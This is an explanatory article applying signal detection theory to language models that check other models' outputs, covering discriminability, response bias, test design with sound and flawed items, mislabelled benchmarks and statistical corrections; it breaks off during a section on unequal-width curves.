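# Response bias and discriminability in language models that check other models' outputs

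## Ability to detect errors and readiness to reject

Language models increasingly check the work of other language models. A worker model writes some code, answers a question or recommends a product, and a second model, the checker, reads the result and accepts or rejects it. (Researchers also call the checker a judge, verifier, overseer, reviewer or validator.) In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list code review, content moderation and compliance review among the current uses. They say checkers are needed because models produce work far faster than people can check it.

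A checker's verdicts depend on its discriminability, which is how well it distinguishes flawed outputs from sound ones, and its response bias, which is its tendency to accept or reject outputs regardless of their quality. A checker that starts to reject more outputs may have become better at detecting errors, or it may only need less evidence of a problem. It catches more errors in both cases, so this count alone can't distinguish them. Signal detection theory, a statistical method from the 1950s, measures the two properties separately.

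In one of the 19 tasks that Chen and colleagues built, a user asks for the best French restaurant in Nashville that meets all three of their criteria, which cover budget, food and service. The checker sees four candidates with their price tiers, seven excerpts from customer reviews, and the worker model's recommendation. In one version, the recommendation is Le Sel, in price tier 2 of 4, which meets all three criteria. In the other, it is Chateau West, in tier 3, which breaks the budget criterion, and one of the excerpts describes an $80 "substandard meal for two". The prompt describes the checker as an independent quality-control reviewer and the assistant as sometimes wrong. The checker must return ACCEPT or REJECT.

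### The four outcomes

An output can be sound or flawed, and the checker can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed output (Chateau West) | Hit | Miss |
| Sound output (Le Sel) | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Rejection counts as the positive response throughout, because the checker's job is to detect errors. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the checker rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly rejects. The miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct acceptances is 1 − F, so H and F carry all the information in the table. (Textbooks usually call the last cell a "correct rejection", meaning that the observer rightly said no signal was there. For a checker that cell holds an acceptance, so the usual name would mislead.)

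Many papers on language models use the opposite convention and count acceptance as positive, so their "true positive rate" is 1 − F and their "true negative rate" is H. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on faulty high-school Python programs. They reported true positive rates mostly above 96% and true negative rates typically below 25%, which means F was mostly below 4% and H was typically below 25%. The checkers therefore typically accepted more than three quarters of the flawed feedback, but a reader who mistook the "true positive rate" for a hit rate would think they caught nearly every error.

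### Where the theory comes from

The Association for Psychological Science's award profile *John Swets* traces the idea to Second World War radar experts, who had to pick out a few meaningful signals from random noise. The theory took shape in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there about ideal signal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied them to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. David Green, then a graduate student, and John Swets, a new assistant professor, extended Tanner's ideas into a general theory of detection. In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy calls Green and Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, the classic summary of the early work.

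Part of the idea came from earlier work in psychology. In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed that a sensation is a noisy measurement, so the lighter of two weights will sometimes feel heavier. On this view, a person who picks the wrong weight is reporting what they felt rather than guessing. The article on signal detection theory in the OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, traces the theory from Fechner to diagnostic medicine, which adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s to assess tests.

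*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) is closer to the present subject because it analyses people who oversee automated alarms in factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that the same measures can be applied to a human, a machine or the two working together.

### Two curves and a threshold

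The theory assumes that all the evidence combines into a single number. In Landy's example, someone on a foggy night half hears footsteps and half sees a figure, and the combined number is usually larger when somebody is there. For a checker, the number is a suspicion score, which measures how strongly an output looks flawed. The score varies even among outputs of the same kind. A sound recommendation may come with one negative review, and a flawed one may look fine on everything but a price tier. When outputs are plotted by score, the sound ones form one bell curve and the flawed ones form another, further to the right, and the two overlap.

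*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the overlap with a test for glaucoma. In its made-up figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 can come from either kind of eye, so no rule based on pressure alone can sort those readings without error. The doctor can set a threshold, say 30, and diagnose glaucoma at or above it. If the doctor lowers the threshold, they find more of the diseased eyes but also alarm more healthy patients. With the same evidence, changing the threshold raises or lowers hits and false alarms together.

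Unlike eye pressure, a checker's suspicion score has no natural unit, so the theory uses the standard deviation of the bell curves, a measure of their width. The function z converts a share into a distance in that unit. On a standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point with a share p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

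The two measures follow in a few lines. Put the zero point midway between the curves, and let d′ (read "d prime") stand for the distance between their means. The flawed outputs then have a mean of d′/2 and the sound outputs a mean of −d′/2. The checker rejects whenever the suspicion score exceeds a threshold at c. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes out this model for a memory test in which people answer "yes" to words they recognise. With "reject" in place of "yes", it reads:

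H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the inverse of z: it turns a distance back into a share. Applying z to both sides gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the discriminability, and adding them leaves the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the curves coincide and the checker rejects sound and flawed outputs equally often. A c of 0 puts the threshold midway between the curves, where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. A negative c puts it further left, so the checker rejects more outputs of both kinds, and a positive c makes it reject fewer. Both formulas assume two normal curves of equal width, but Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal widths in all three language models tested.

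Published values of c need care because sources differ on its zero point and sign. Landy measures c from the mean of the no-signal curve. In his worked example, an observer scores 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 no-signal trials, which gives d′ = 1.17 and c = 0.385. Measured from the midpoint between the means of the two curves, the same observer has c = −0.20, a slight bias towards "yes". The OECS article describes c as a distance from the midpoint, with negative values for a readiness to say "yes", but its formula and tables contradict this by omitting the minus sign. Counting acceptance as the positive response also reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged, so d′ is safer to compare across papers.

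The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows how H and F change as the threshold moves from one end to the other, with F plotted along the bottom and H up the side. When the threshold is at the far right, the checker rejects nothing and both rates are 0. At the far left, it rejects everything and both are 1. The curve therefore runs from the lower left corner to the upper right. For a checker with no discriminability, it is the straight diagonal. The larger d′ is, the more the curve bows towards the upper left corner, where the checker would catch every error and raise no false alarms. So d′ determines which curve a checker is on, and c determines its position on that curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number.

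Swets and colleagues give a case of movement along a single curve. A radiologist who orders follow-up whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With the threshold at 2%, the figures might be 95 and 50. The formulas give d′ = 1.68 for the stricter rule and 1.64 for the more lenient one, practically the same, while c goes from 0 to −0.82. The radiologist reads the images no better than before. The lower threshold finds 15 more cancers in every 100 and alarms 30 more healthy women in every 100. (Swets and colleagues say that "accuracy" stays constant here. They mean discriminability, not the percentage of correct decisions.)

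### Two checkers with the same accuracy

Suppose two checkers each judge 100 sound and 100 flawed outputs. Checker A rejects 80 of the flawed outputs and 20 of the sound ones. Checker B rejects 98 of the flawed outputs and 38 of the sound ones. A is right 80 + 80 = 160 times, and B is right 98 + 62 = 160 times, so both are 80% accurate. The table also shows the equal-width model's predictions for each checker if its d′ stayed the same and only its threshold moved.

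| | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Checker B | 98 | 38 | 80% | 2.36 | −0.87 |
| A, threshold lowered until H = 0.98 | 98 | 64 | 67% | 1.68 | −1.21 |
| B, threshold moved to the midpoint | 88 | 12 | 88% | 2.36 | 0 |

A and B have the same accuracy, and both have an informedness (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) of 0.60, even though B separates sound from flawed outputs considerably better. B loses this advantage because it rejects too readily, at least if the two kinds of mistake matter equally. If B's threshold were set so that it wrongly rejected only 20 sound outputs, as A does, it would catch about 94 of the flawed ones, compared with A's 80.

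The hit rates differ, 98% against 80%, but they can't show whether the difference lies in the ability to detect errors or in the readiness to reject. Checker A could also reach 98% by rejecting 64 of the sound outputs, without getting any better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. A checker that rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. The OECS article gives the example of a memory test in which a person with complete amnesia answers "yes" to every face and so "recognises" all 25 of the faces seen earlier.

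Accuracy can also differ when, according to the theory, ability does not. In another OECS example, one participant reports recognising 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, while a second reports recognising 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, but their accuracies are 84% and 74%, from which most people would conclude that the first has the better memory. The second participant just says "yes" more readily, with c at about −1.

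Accuracy also depends on the proportion of flawed outputs in the test. A and B tie at 80% only because the test held equal numbers of sound and flawed outputs. If 10 outputs in 100 were flawed, A would still score 80% and B would drop to about 66%, although neither checker had changed. Jain and colleagues found this effect in real data. Only about 7.5% of the feedback in their human-labelled set was invalid, so a checker that accepted every item would have been right more than 92% of the time, and high overall accuracy often hid very low hit rates.

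Checkers A and B need different repairs. A's threshold is already at the midpoint, which is the most accurate place for it on an evenly split test. Lowering it would catch more errors but add even more false alarms. A can do better only if its two curves move further apart, which takes a more capable model or better evidence for it to judge by. B's curves are already further apart than A's. Moving B's threshold to the midpoint would cut the number of sound outputs it wrongly rejects from 38 to 12 and raise its accuracy to 88%, but B would miss 10 more errors. If a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, B's threshold may be better left where it is. Replacing B with a stronger model would not by itself fix the over-rejection, because a stronger model can have just as low a threshold. Chen and colleagues also say that weak sensitivity calls for a more capable model and a misplaced criterion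 calls for recalibration.

All of this assumes that a language model's threshold, or criterion (c), can change while its discriminability stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on models that judged whether a text was written by AI. The prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written, and the experimenters raised that figure from 20% to 80%. If the assumption holds, the higher figure should make a model answer "AI" more readily without changing how well it tells the texts apart. The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and raising the stated share affected mainly the criterion, so the assumption held approximately. In the other 24 comparisons the criterion did not change at all, because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text whichever share the prompt stated.

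That is decent support for applying the theory to language models, though the task was recognising AI-written text, not finding errors. It also means that c depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a value measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another. Some settings that change the verdicts affect more than the criterion. Cacioli tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, could be used to shift the criterion. Raising it did so, but also increased AUC.

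## Preparing sound and flawed outputs for the test

Because c depends on the prompt as well as the checker, an experimenter who wants to know what changed a checker's verdicts has to keep the rest of the prompt the same. The experimenter does much of this work when choosing the outputs.

The test needs sound outputs as well as flawed ones. With flawed outputs alone, the experimenter learns only H, and Landy points out that estimating d′ and c also requires F. A hit rate of 98% is equally consistent with a checker that has d′ = 4.1 and a threshold at the midpoint and with one that has d′ = 0 and c = −2.05, which rejects 98% of all outputs, whether sound or flawed.

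### Matched pairs

Ideally, the sound and flawed outputs are two answers to the same task that differ only in the error. If the flawed outputs came from harder tasks or were longer, a checker could get a fairly high d′ by rejecting whatever looked hard or long.

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, assembled 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Both modules in a pair answer the same specification, compile and have the same inputs and outputs, but one passes its simulation tests and the other fails them. Mahmud removed file names and any comments that hinted at the answer. The checker sees one module at a time, because a deployed checker has no correct twin to compare with. (Jin and Chen, whom Mahmud cites, used paired programs in Python.)

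Pairs are enough to measure d′ and c once, but testing whether an instruction or explanation changes them requires having the checker judge the same outputs again with only that part of the prompt altered. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant tasks, the candidates, the reviews and their order stay the same while either the worker model's account of its steps or the labels on the reviews change. Any difference in verdicts must then come from the altered part or from chance. Comparing explained and unexplained outputs from ordinary use wouldn't support this conclusion, because a worker model may explain itself at greater length when the task is harder.

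### Planted and natural errors

The easiest way to get a pair is to take a sound output and break it. The experimenter then knows what the error is and where it is, and the two versions differ in nothing else. Natural errors, the ones worker models make on their own, are closer to the errors a deployed checker has to catch, but somebody has to find and confirm them. The pairs are also less closely matched. In 97 of Mahmud's 114 pairs, the flawed module is a real failure of a code-writing model and the sound one is a benchmark's reference solution, so the two may differ in style too.

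For 42 of the circuits, Mahmud had both a natural bug and a planted one made by changing a single operator. In 504 checks of each type, twelve checkers missed the natural bug 28 times and the planted bug 9 times. They wrongly rejected the sound module, which was the same in both conditions, at similar rates (22% and 21%). Those rates give a d′ of roughly 2.4 for natural bugs and 2.9 for planted ones. These figures are crude because they pool checkers with different thresholds, but they suggest that simple planted errors make checkers look more discerning than they are. Mahmud's tentative explanation is that a swapped operator changes one visible token, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right.

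More elaborate ways of planting bugs may narrow the gap. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people experienced in Python tried to tell model-made bugs from real ones and were right 55% of the time. They called 65% of the real bugs and 55% of the synthetic ones real, which gives a d′ of 0.26. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones. But these comparisons tested only how natural the bugs looked, and a bug that looks natural to a programmer can still be easy for a checker to catch.

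Natural errors take a lot of work to label. For *OptArgus* (2026), experts in operations research reviewed 6,292 optimisation models written by 13 language models. They labelled only the broad category of each error, and the benchmark left out harder problems because experts could not certify them at that scale. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in model responses, recruited 44 native speakers from four countries and kept an error only if every human validator agreed on it. This rule makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also discards debatable errors, which could be the hardest for checkers.

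Published papers are another source of errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collects 91 errors from 83 papers, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides both sound and flawed solutions, in five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either validated each long-form solution or marked the specific errors in it.

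A sensible test uses both planted and natural errors. Planted errors suit comparisons between instructions or explanations, where the sound and flawed outputs in each pair must differ only in the error. A smaller set of natural errors shows whether the hit rate is as high on the mistakes that worker models make themselves.

### Errors that are hard enough to miss

If a checker catches every flawed output, no instruction can raise its hit rate, and a modest loss of ability may not lower it. Chen and colleagues' checkers caught 99.3% of the errors when given no account of the worker model's steps and 100% when given the most detailed one. The checkers could always see the review that exposed the error, so the result shows that a confident account doesn't make them ignore visible evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled whether such an account could keep checkers from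 finding an error that takes some work to find.

Some of the errors should be hard to find. In the restaurant task, an experimenter could delete the price tiers and leave the $80 meal mentioned in only one of fifty reviews. The material must still contain some evidence of the error, because otherwise no checker can tell the sound version from the flawed one, and the item has a d′ of 0.

Removing easy errors also makes a test harder, but it changes what the test measures. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that models inserted into scientific papers, removed the errors that an easy prompt exposed. This step eliminated nearly all the implementation mistakes among the errors GPT-5 inserted, so a hit rate on the remaining errors does not describe the original mix.

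Experimenters who want difficult items should also choose them with models that won't take the test. Mahmud set aside a hard subset of 22 pairs on which at least half of the 12 checkers had made a mistake. Average accuracy fell from 86% on the full set to 67% on the subset. Mahmud warns that the lower figure is not a fair estimate for the 12 checkers, because he chose the pairs based on their mistakes.

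### Controls for an added explanation

An explanation attached to an output makes the prompt longer, adds claims that may be true or false, and usually supports one verdict. If the checker then rejects more outputs, any of these could be the reason. To separate them, researchers need several versions of the added text, each attached to both sound and flawed outputs.

| Text added to the output | What the comparison isolates |
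|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline |
| Filler on the same topic, with no claims about the output | The effect of length |
| True claims about the output, at the same length | The effect of claims as such |
| False claims about the output, at the same length | Whether the checker tests the claims |
| Reasons to reject, at the same length | Whether the checker follows the direction of the argument |

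Chen and colleagues had no filler condition to test directly whether length raised false alarms. Their more detailed accounts were also longer, but they argue from the pattern of results that length wasn't the cause. Compared with no account, the odds of a false alarm were 1.40 times as high with a concise account, 2.82 times with a detailed one and 2.71 times with the longest. The longest account raised the odds no more than the second longest, which is fair evidence against an effect of length alone. They also point out that labelling the reviews changed false alarms by 20 to 32 points while the account stayed the same length, but this shows only that other things matter too.

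Their design also can't separate the effects of true and false claims. The longest account includes the claim that the recommended restaurant meets the budget criterion, which is true of Le Sel and false of Chateau West. False claims about the recommendation therefore appeared only with flawed outputs, nearly all of which the checkers were already rejecting. The design has no sound outputs with false claims attached, such as a recommendation of Le Sel that puts it in price tier 1 when it is in tier 2.

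Every explanation in the experiment also supported the recommendation. If an explanation for accepting makes a checker reject more often, an equally long case for rejecting can help show why. If both increase rejections by a similar amount, elaborate text probably makes the checker more likely to reject whatever its content. If the case for rejecting has a much larger effect, the content of the argument must also affect the checker's decisions.

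### Wrong labels

All these comparisons assume that the outputs labelled sound really are sound. A small share of mistakes does surprising damage, especially to the scores of good checkers. Take a checker with H = 0.98 and F = 0.02, so d′ = 4.11 and c = 0. Now let 5% of the "sound" outputs contain an error that nobody noticed. The checker rejects 98% of those, quite rightly, and the test counts each rejection as a false alarm:

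F = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068

When 5% of the "sound" outputs contain hidden errors, the measured false-alarm rate more than triples and d′ drops to 3.54. The criterion c moves from 0 to −0.28, so the checker appears readier to reject than it is. If instead 5% of the "flawed" outputs are actually sound, d′ falls by the same amount and c rises to +0.28. For a weaker checker, with H = 0.80 and F = 0.20, hidden errors in 5% of the sound outputs have a smaller effect, lowering d′ from 1.68 to 1.58.

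Mahmud's benchmark contains almost exactly this case. In six of its original 120 pairs (5%), the "buggy" module worked correctly and had failed its tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six modules accounted for half of the bugs that the 12 checkers had supposedly missed. Most checkers also seemed to have a blind spot for bugs from one code generator, missing 30–50% of them, but Mahmud traced all of these apparent misses to three of the six modules.

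Automatic tests are a convenient way to label code as sound or flawed, but they can mislabel it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set that experts had already screened once. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4%. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so valid solutions without a function of that name failed. Because OpenAI selected problems that were more likely to be faulty, 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, but about 82 faulty problems would still be 16% of the 500.

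OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Tests that are too strict label correct code as flawed, so a checker's correct decision to accept it counts as a miss. Tests that cover too little label incomplete code as sound, so a correct decision to reject it counts as a false alarm. OpenAI's human reviewers found that low coverage was the most common problem, affecting 9.4% of the tasks, while its model-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

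OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce reference solutions or problem details from SWE-bench Verified. A checker that has memorized the right answer can reject a flawed output without finding the error, so public benchmarks can inflate d′ even when every label is correct.

Comparison with a reference answer has similar problems. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) studied a system that answers questions by querying a database. The benchmark's rule, which requires a result identical to the reference, marked 54.2% of the system's answers correct. The rule counts 0.83 as wrong when the reference has 83%, and some of the reference queries are mistaken.

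An experimenter also cannot assume that a document is free of errors before one is planted in it. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 made 196 suggestions across 50 scientific papers, and that 136 of these identified genuine inconsistencies the papers' authors had missed. A test that used such papers as sound items would count a checker's correct detections as false alarms.

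Language models can help with the screening. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model reviewed 100 questions from a mathematics benchmark, and 98% of the questions it flagged as invalid were invalid. That figure leaves out any invalid questions it passed, so people should also check a sample of the items the model approved. The screening model shouldn't be the checker under test, because its own judgments would then help determine the labels it is scored against.

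### How many items, and which analysis

Running a checker several times on the same output is easy, but it makes a small test look large. Mahmud took five verdicts per module from three checkers, and all five agreed on 93–94% of the modules, so the fifth verdict added very little. An experimenter needs more outputs to learn how the checker would do on outputs outside the test.

A standard formula from survey statistics puts a number on this. If N items each get m runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same item, the verdicts are worth about

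N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Chen and colleagues had 19 sound recommendations and ran each three times under each condition, so every checker gave 57 verdicts. With ρ = 0.9, an illustrative figure, those 57 are worth about 20. For a false-alarm rate of 40%, the margin of error is then about 21 percentage points either way, and not the 13 that 57 independent verdicts would give. Adding runs hardly helps, since even an unlimited number on 19 items would be worth only 21 independent verdicts. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 20% to within 5 points takes about 250 sound items.

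Chen and colleagues allowed for this by treating the item as the unit of analysis. In one check, they drew 19 items at random, with repeats allowed, kept all the verdicts on each item together, and recalculated the result. They did this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. The sound and flawed versions of a task should also stay together in resampling, because they share whatever makes the task easy or hard.

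The experimenter should also fix the analysis before seeing any verdicts, because even small decisions affect H and F. Chen and colleagues dropped the nine replies that their software couldn't read, whereas in Mahmud's accuracy figures, unreadable replies and abstentions count as mistakes. Both choices are defensible, but an experimenter who has already seen the results may lean towards the one that gives the more interesting result.

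Venkat and Anjali show how to guard against this. Their system gives each answer a confidence score and withholds answers that score too low. The score worked poorly on one benchmark, so they wrote a new scoring rule. Before generating answers for a second benchmark, they registered the rule with its thresholds, exclusions and four hypotheses, and recorded a hash of the code, which would reveal any later change. On the second benchmark, the new rule raised AUC from 0.566 to 0.725, as they had predicted. They also reported every departure from the plan and another registered check that fell short of the effect they had required.

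## Calculating discriminability and bias from the verdicts

For each checker and condition, the experimenter has four counts: how many outputs were flawed, how many of those the checker rejected, how many were sound, and how many of those it rejected. d′ and c are easy to calculate from these counts, but it is harder to tell how precise the estimates are and whether a change in d′ reflects a real change in discriminability.

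### From counts to estimates

The function z is infinite at 0 and at 1, so a checker that rejects every flawed output, or none of the sound ones, would have an infinite d′. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (flawed outputs + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (sound outputs + 1)

Checker A from the first section rejected 80 of 100 flawed outputs and 20 of 100 sound ones. Its corrected rates are 80.5/101 = 0.797 and 20.5/101 = 0.203, which give d′ = 1.66, compared with 1.68 from the raw rates. The criterion c is 0 either way. In Landy's example, with 60 trials of each kind, the correction lowers d′ from 1.17 to 1.15.

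An older rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind that rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared this rule with the log-linear correction by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of true d′, threshold and number of trials. The log-linear correction usually came closer to the true d′ and always underestimated it on average, whereas the older rule could overestimate or underestimate it. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the log-linear estimates averaged 2.98 and the older rule's estimates averaged 3.12.

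*Methods to estimate the variance of some indices* (Suero, Privado and Botella, 2017) chose the older rule over the log-linear correction, partly because Hautus had simulated observers with unrealistically low thresholds and very high hit rates. That objection is weaker here, because a language model that checks other models can easily have a hit rate close to 100%. Experimenters should apply the same rule to every condition, or a difference between two conditions may come from the correction. The conditions should also have equal numbers of items, because the log-linear correction pulls rates from small samples further towards 50% than rates from large ones.

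The estimates also need margins of error. A standard approximation, which Suero and colleagues trace to Gourevitch and Galanter, gives the variance of d′ as

Var(d′) = H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₂ φ(z(F))²]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flawed and sound outputs, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. Each term starts from the ordinary variance of a proportion, H(1 − H)/n₁. Dividing by φ² converts it into the units of z. Where the curve is low, out in the tails, a small change in H moves z(H) a long way, so the variance is large.

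For Checker A, φ(0.84) is 0.28, and each term is 0.16 / (100 × 0.0784) = 0.0204. The terms sum to 0.041, and the square root of that, 0.20, is the standard error of d′. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so d′ is 1.68 ± 0.40. The standard error of c is half that of d′, because c is half of a sum of the same two terms, so the 95% interval for c is 0 ± 0.20.

Checker B, which rejected 98 flawed outputs and 38 sound ones, has d′ = 2.36 ± 0.62. Its interval is wider than checker A's because a hit rate of 98% lies far out in the tail of the normal distribution. If the two checkers saw separate sets of outputs, they differ by 0.68 ± 0.74 in d′ and 0.87 ± 0.37 in c. So 100 outputs of each kind are enough to establish that B rejects more readily than A, but not that B is better at detecting errors. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many outputs.

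The formula also assumes independent verdicts. When a checker judges the same outputs several times, n₁ and n₂ should be the effective numbers of verdicts from the previous section. With 20 effective verdicts of each kind instead of 100, Checker A's d′ would be 1.68 ± 0.89, a very imprecise estimate.

Suero and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated experiments with 20 to 80 trials of each kind and found that it sometimes greatly overestimates the variance. They recommend Miller's exact method, which calculates z for every possible number of hits from 0 to n₁ and finds the variance of these values, weighting each by its binomial probability. The method then does the same for false alarms and adds the two variances.

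### When the checker rejects every flawed output

The log-linear correction makes a perfect hit rate usable, but the resulting discriminability estimate depends on the size of the test. A checker that rejects every flawed output and 20% of the sound ones would get a different estimate on a larger test, even if both rates stayed the same.

| Outputs of each kind | Corrected H | z(H) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
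| 50 | 0.990 | 2.33 | 3.15 | −0.76 |
| 500 | 0.999 | 3.09 | 3.93 | −1.13 |

The checker behaves identically in both rows, but with the larger test d′ is 0.78 higher and c suggests a greater readiness to reject. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, call such corrections arbitrary. When performance is at ceiling, the choice of correction largely determines the result.

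When a checker rejects every flawed output, it is better to report a lower limit on d′. A checker with a true hit rate of 94% would reject 50 flawed outputs out of 50 about one time in 20. If we take 94% as the lower limit on the hit rate and F is 20%, d′ is at least about 2.4. For 500 out of 500, the lower limit on the hit rate is 99.4%, and d′ is at least about 3.35. Neither test sets an upper limit on d′.

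Ceiling effects are an even bigger problem when comparing two conditions, because they can make a change in threshold look like a loss of ability. Say the checker rejects all 50 flawed outputs both with and without some new instruction, while the instruction raises its false-alarm rate from 20% to 40%. The corrected d′ falls from 3.15 to 2.58. The same results could occur if the instruction only lowered the threshold, raising the true hit rate from 98% to 99.6% and leaving the true d′ at 2.90. With those hit rates, the checker would reject all 50 flawed outputs in both conditions about 30% of the time. The improvement in the hit rate that would offset the extra false alarms is too small to see in 50 outputs. Chen and colleagues' near-perfect hit rates create this problem. No correction recovers the missing information, so the experimenter has to use harder errors or collect graded scores.

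### Measures that change when only the threshold moves

Informedness, or J, is simply H − F. Unlike d′, it doesn't assume bell curves and can be calculated even when the hit rate is perfect. But like accuracy, it can change even when discriminability doesn't. The table shows one checker with d′ = 2 at three thresholds, on a test with equal numbers of sound and flawed outputs.

| c | H | F | Accuracy | J | H ÷ F | AUC |
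|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 22 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 5.3 | 0.92 |
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 2.0 | 0.92 |

An instruction that moved c from 0 to −1 would cut J from 0.68 to 0.48 and accuracy from 84% to 74%. Anyone who took J for a measure of ability would conclude that the instruction had made the checker worse at telling sound outputs from flawed ones. A larger test would only make this false conclusion more statistically significant.

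AUC stays the same because it covers all thresholds at once. It equals the chance that a random flawed output gets a higher suspicion score than a random sound one. In the equal-width model, the difference between two such scores has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

which is 0.92 for d′ = 2. Landy proves the general result, that the area under the curve equals the share of correct choices when an observer sees one stimulus of each kind and has to pick out the signal. The proof doesn't need normal curves.

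Treating J as a measure of ability assumes that it stays constant when the threshold moves. In that case H = J + F, and the ROC curve is a straight line parallel to the diagonal. Swets argued that every accuracy index assumes some model of the data. J is therefore suitable only where its model fits, and a straight line rarely fits the ROC curves measured in perception and memory experiments, which are nearly always bowed.

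Psychologists have drawn wrong conclusions from such measures. In one kind of reasoning experiment, people judge whether the conclusion of an argument follows from its premises. They call invalid arguments valid about 70% of the time if the conclusion is believable and about 10% of the time if it isn't. J, the difference between their acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments, is larger for unbelievable conclusions. For about 30 years, researchers took this to mean that people reason better when they don't believe the conclusion, and built theories to explain it. When others collected confidence ratings and plotted the ROC curves, the curves were bowed, and the two conditions differed in response bias, not in accuracy. Replications hadn't exposed the error because they all found the same effect on J.

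The ratio H ÷ F, in the sixth column of the table, rises when a judge becomes more cautious, even if discriminability stays the same. Researchers on eyewitness memory used this ratio to compare police line-ups that show all the photographs together with sequential line-ups, which show them one at a time. Across 72 tests with more than 13,000 witnesses, the ratio was 7.72 for sequential line-ups and 5.78 for the others, and about a third of US police precincts adopted the sequential method. But sequential line-ups make witnesses more cautious, which raises the ratio. Later studies with a total of 5,411 witnesses compared whole ROC curves; none found an advantage for the sequential method, and all found signs that it was worse.

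Someone who has to deploy a checker at a fixed threshold and cares equally about the two error rates will still want to know J at that threshold, but a change in J doesn't show what caused it.

### When the two curves have different widths

The usual calculation of d′ assumes that the suspicion scores of sound and flawed outputs spread equally widely. An experimenter can check this on a z-ROC plot, which shows z(H) against z(F) instead of the raw rates. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the points fall on a straight line with slope 1 and intercept d′. If the spreads differ, the line is still straight, but its slope is the standard deviation of the sound scores divided by that of the flawed scores. In Landy's example, the signal curve, which corresponds to flawed outputs here, is three times as wide as the noise curve, so the slope is 1/3.

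An unequal slope means that d′ depends on where the threshold is. Take a checker whose line has slope 0.6 and intercept 2:

z(H) = 2 + 0.6 × z(F)

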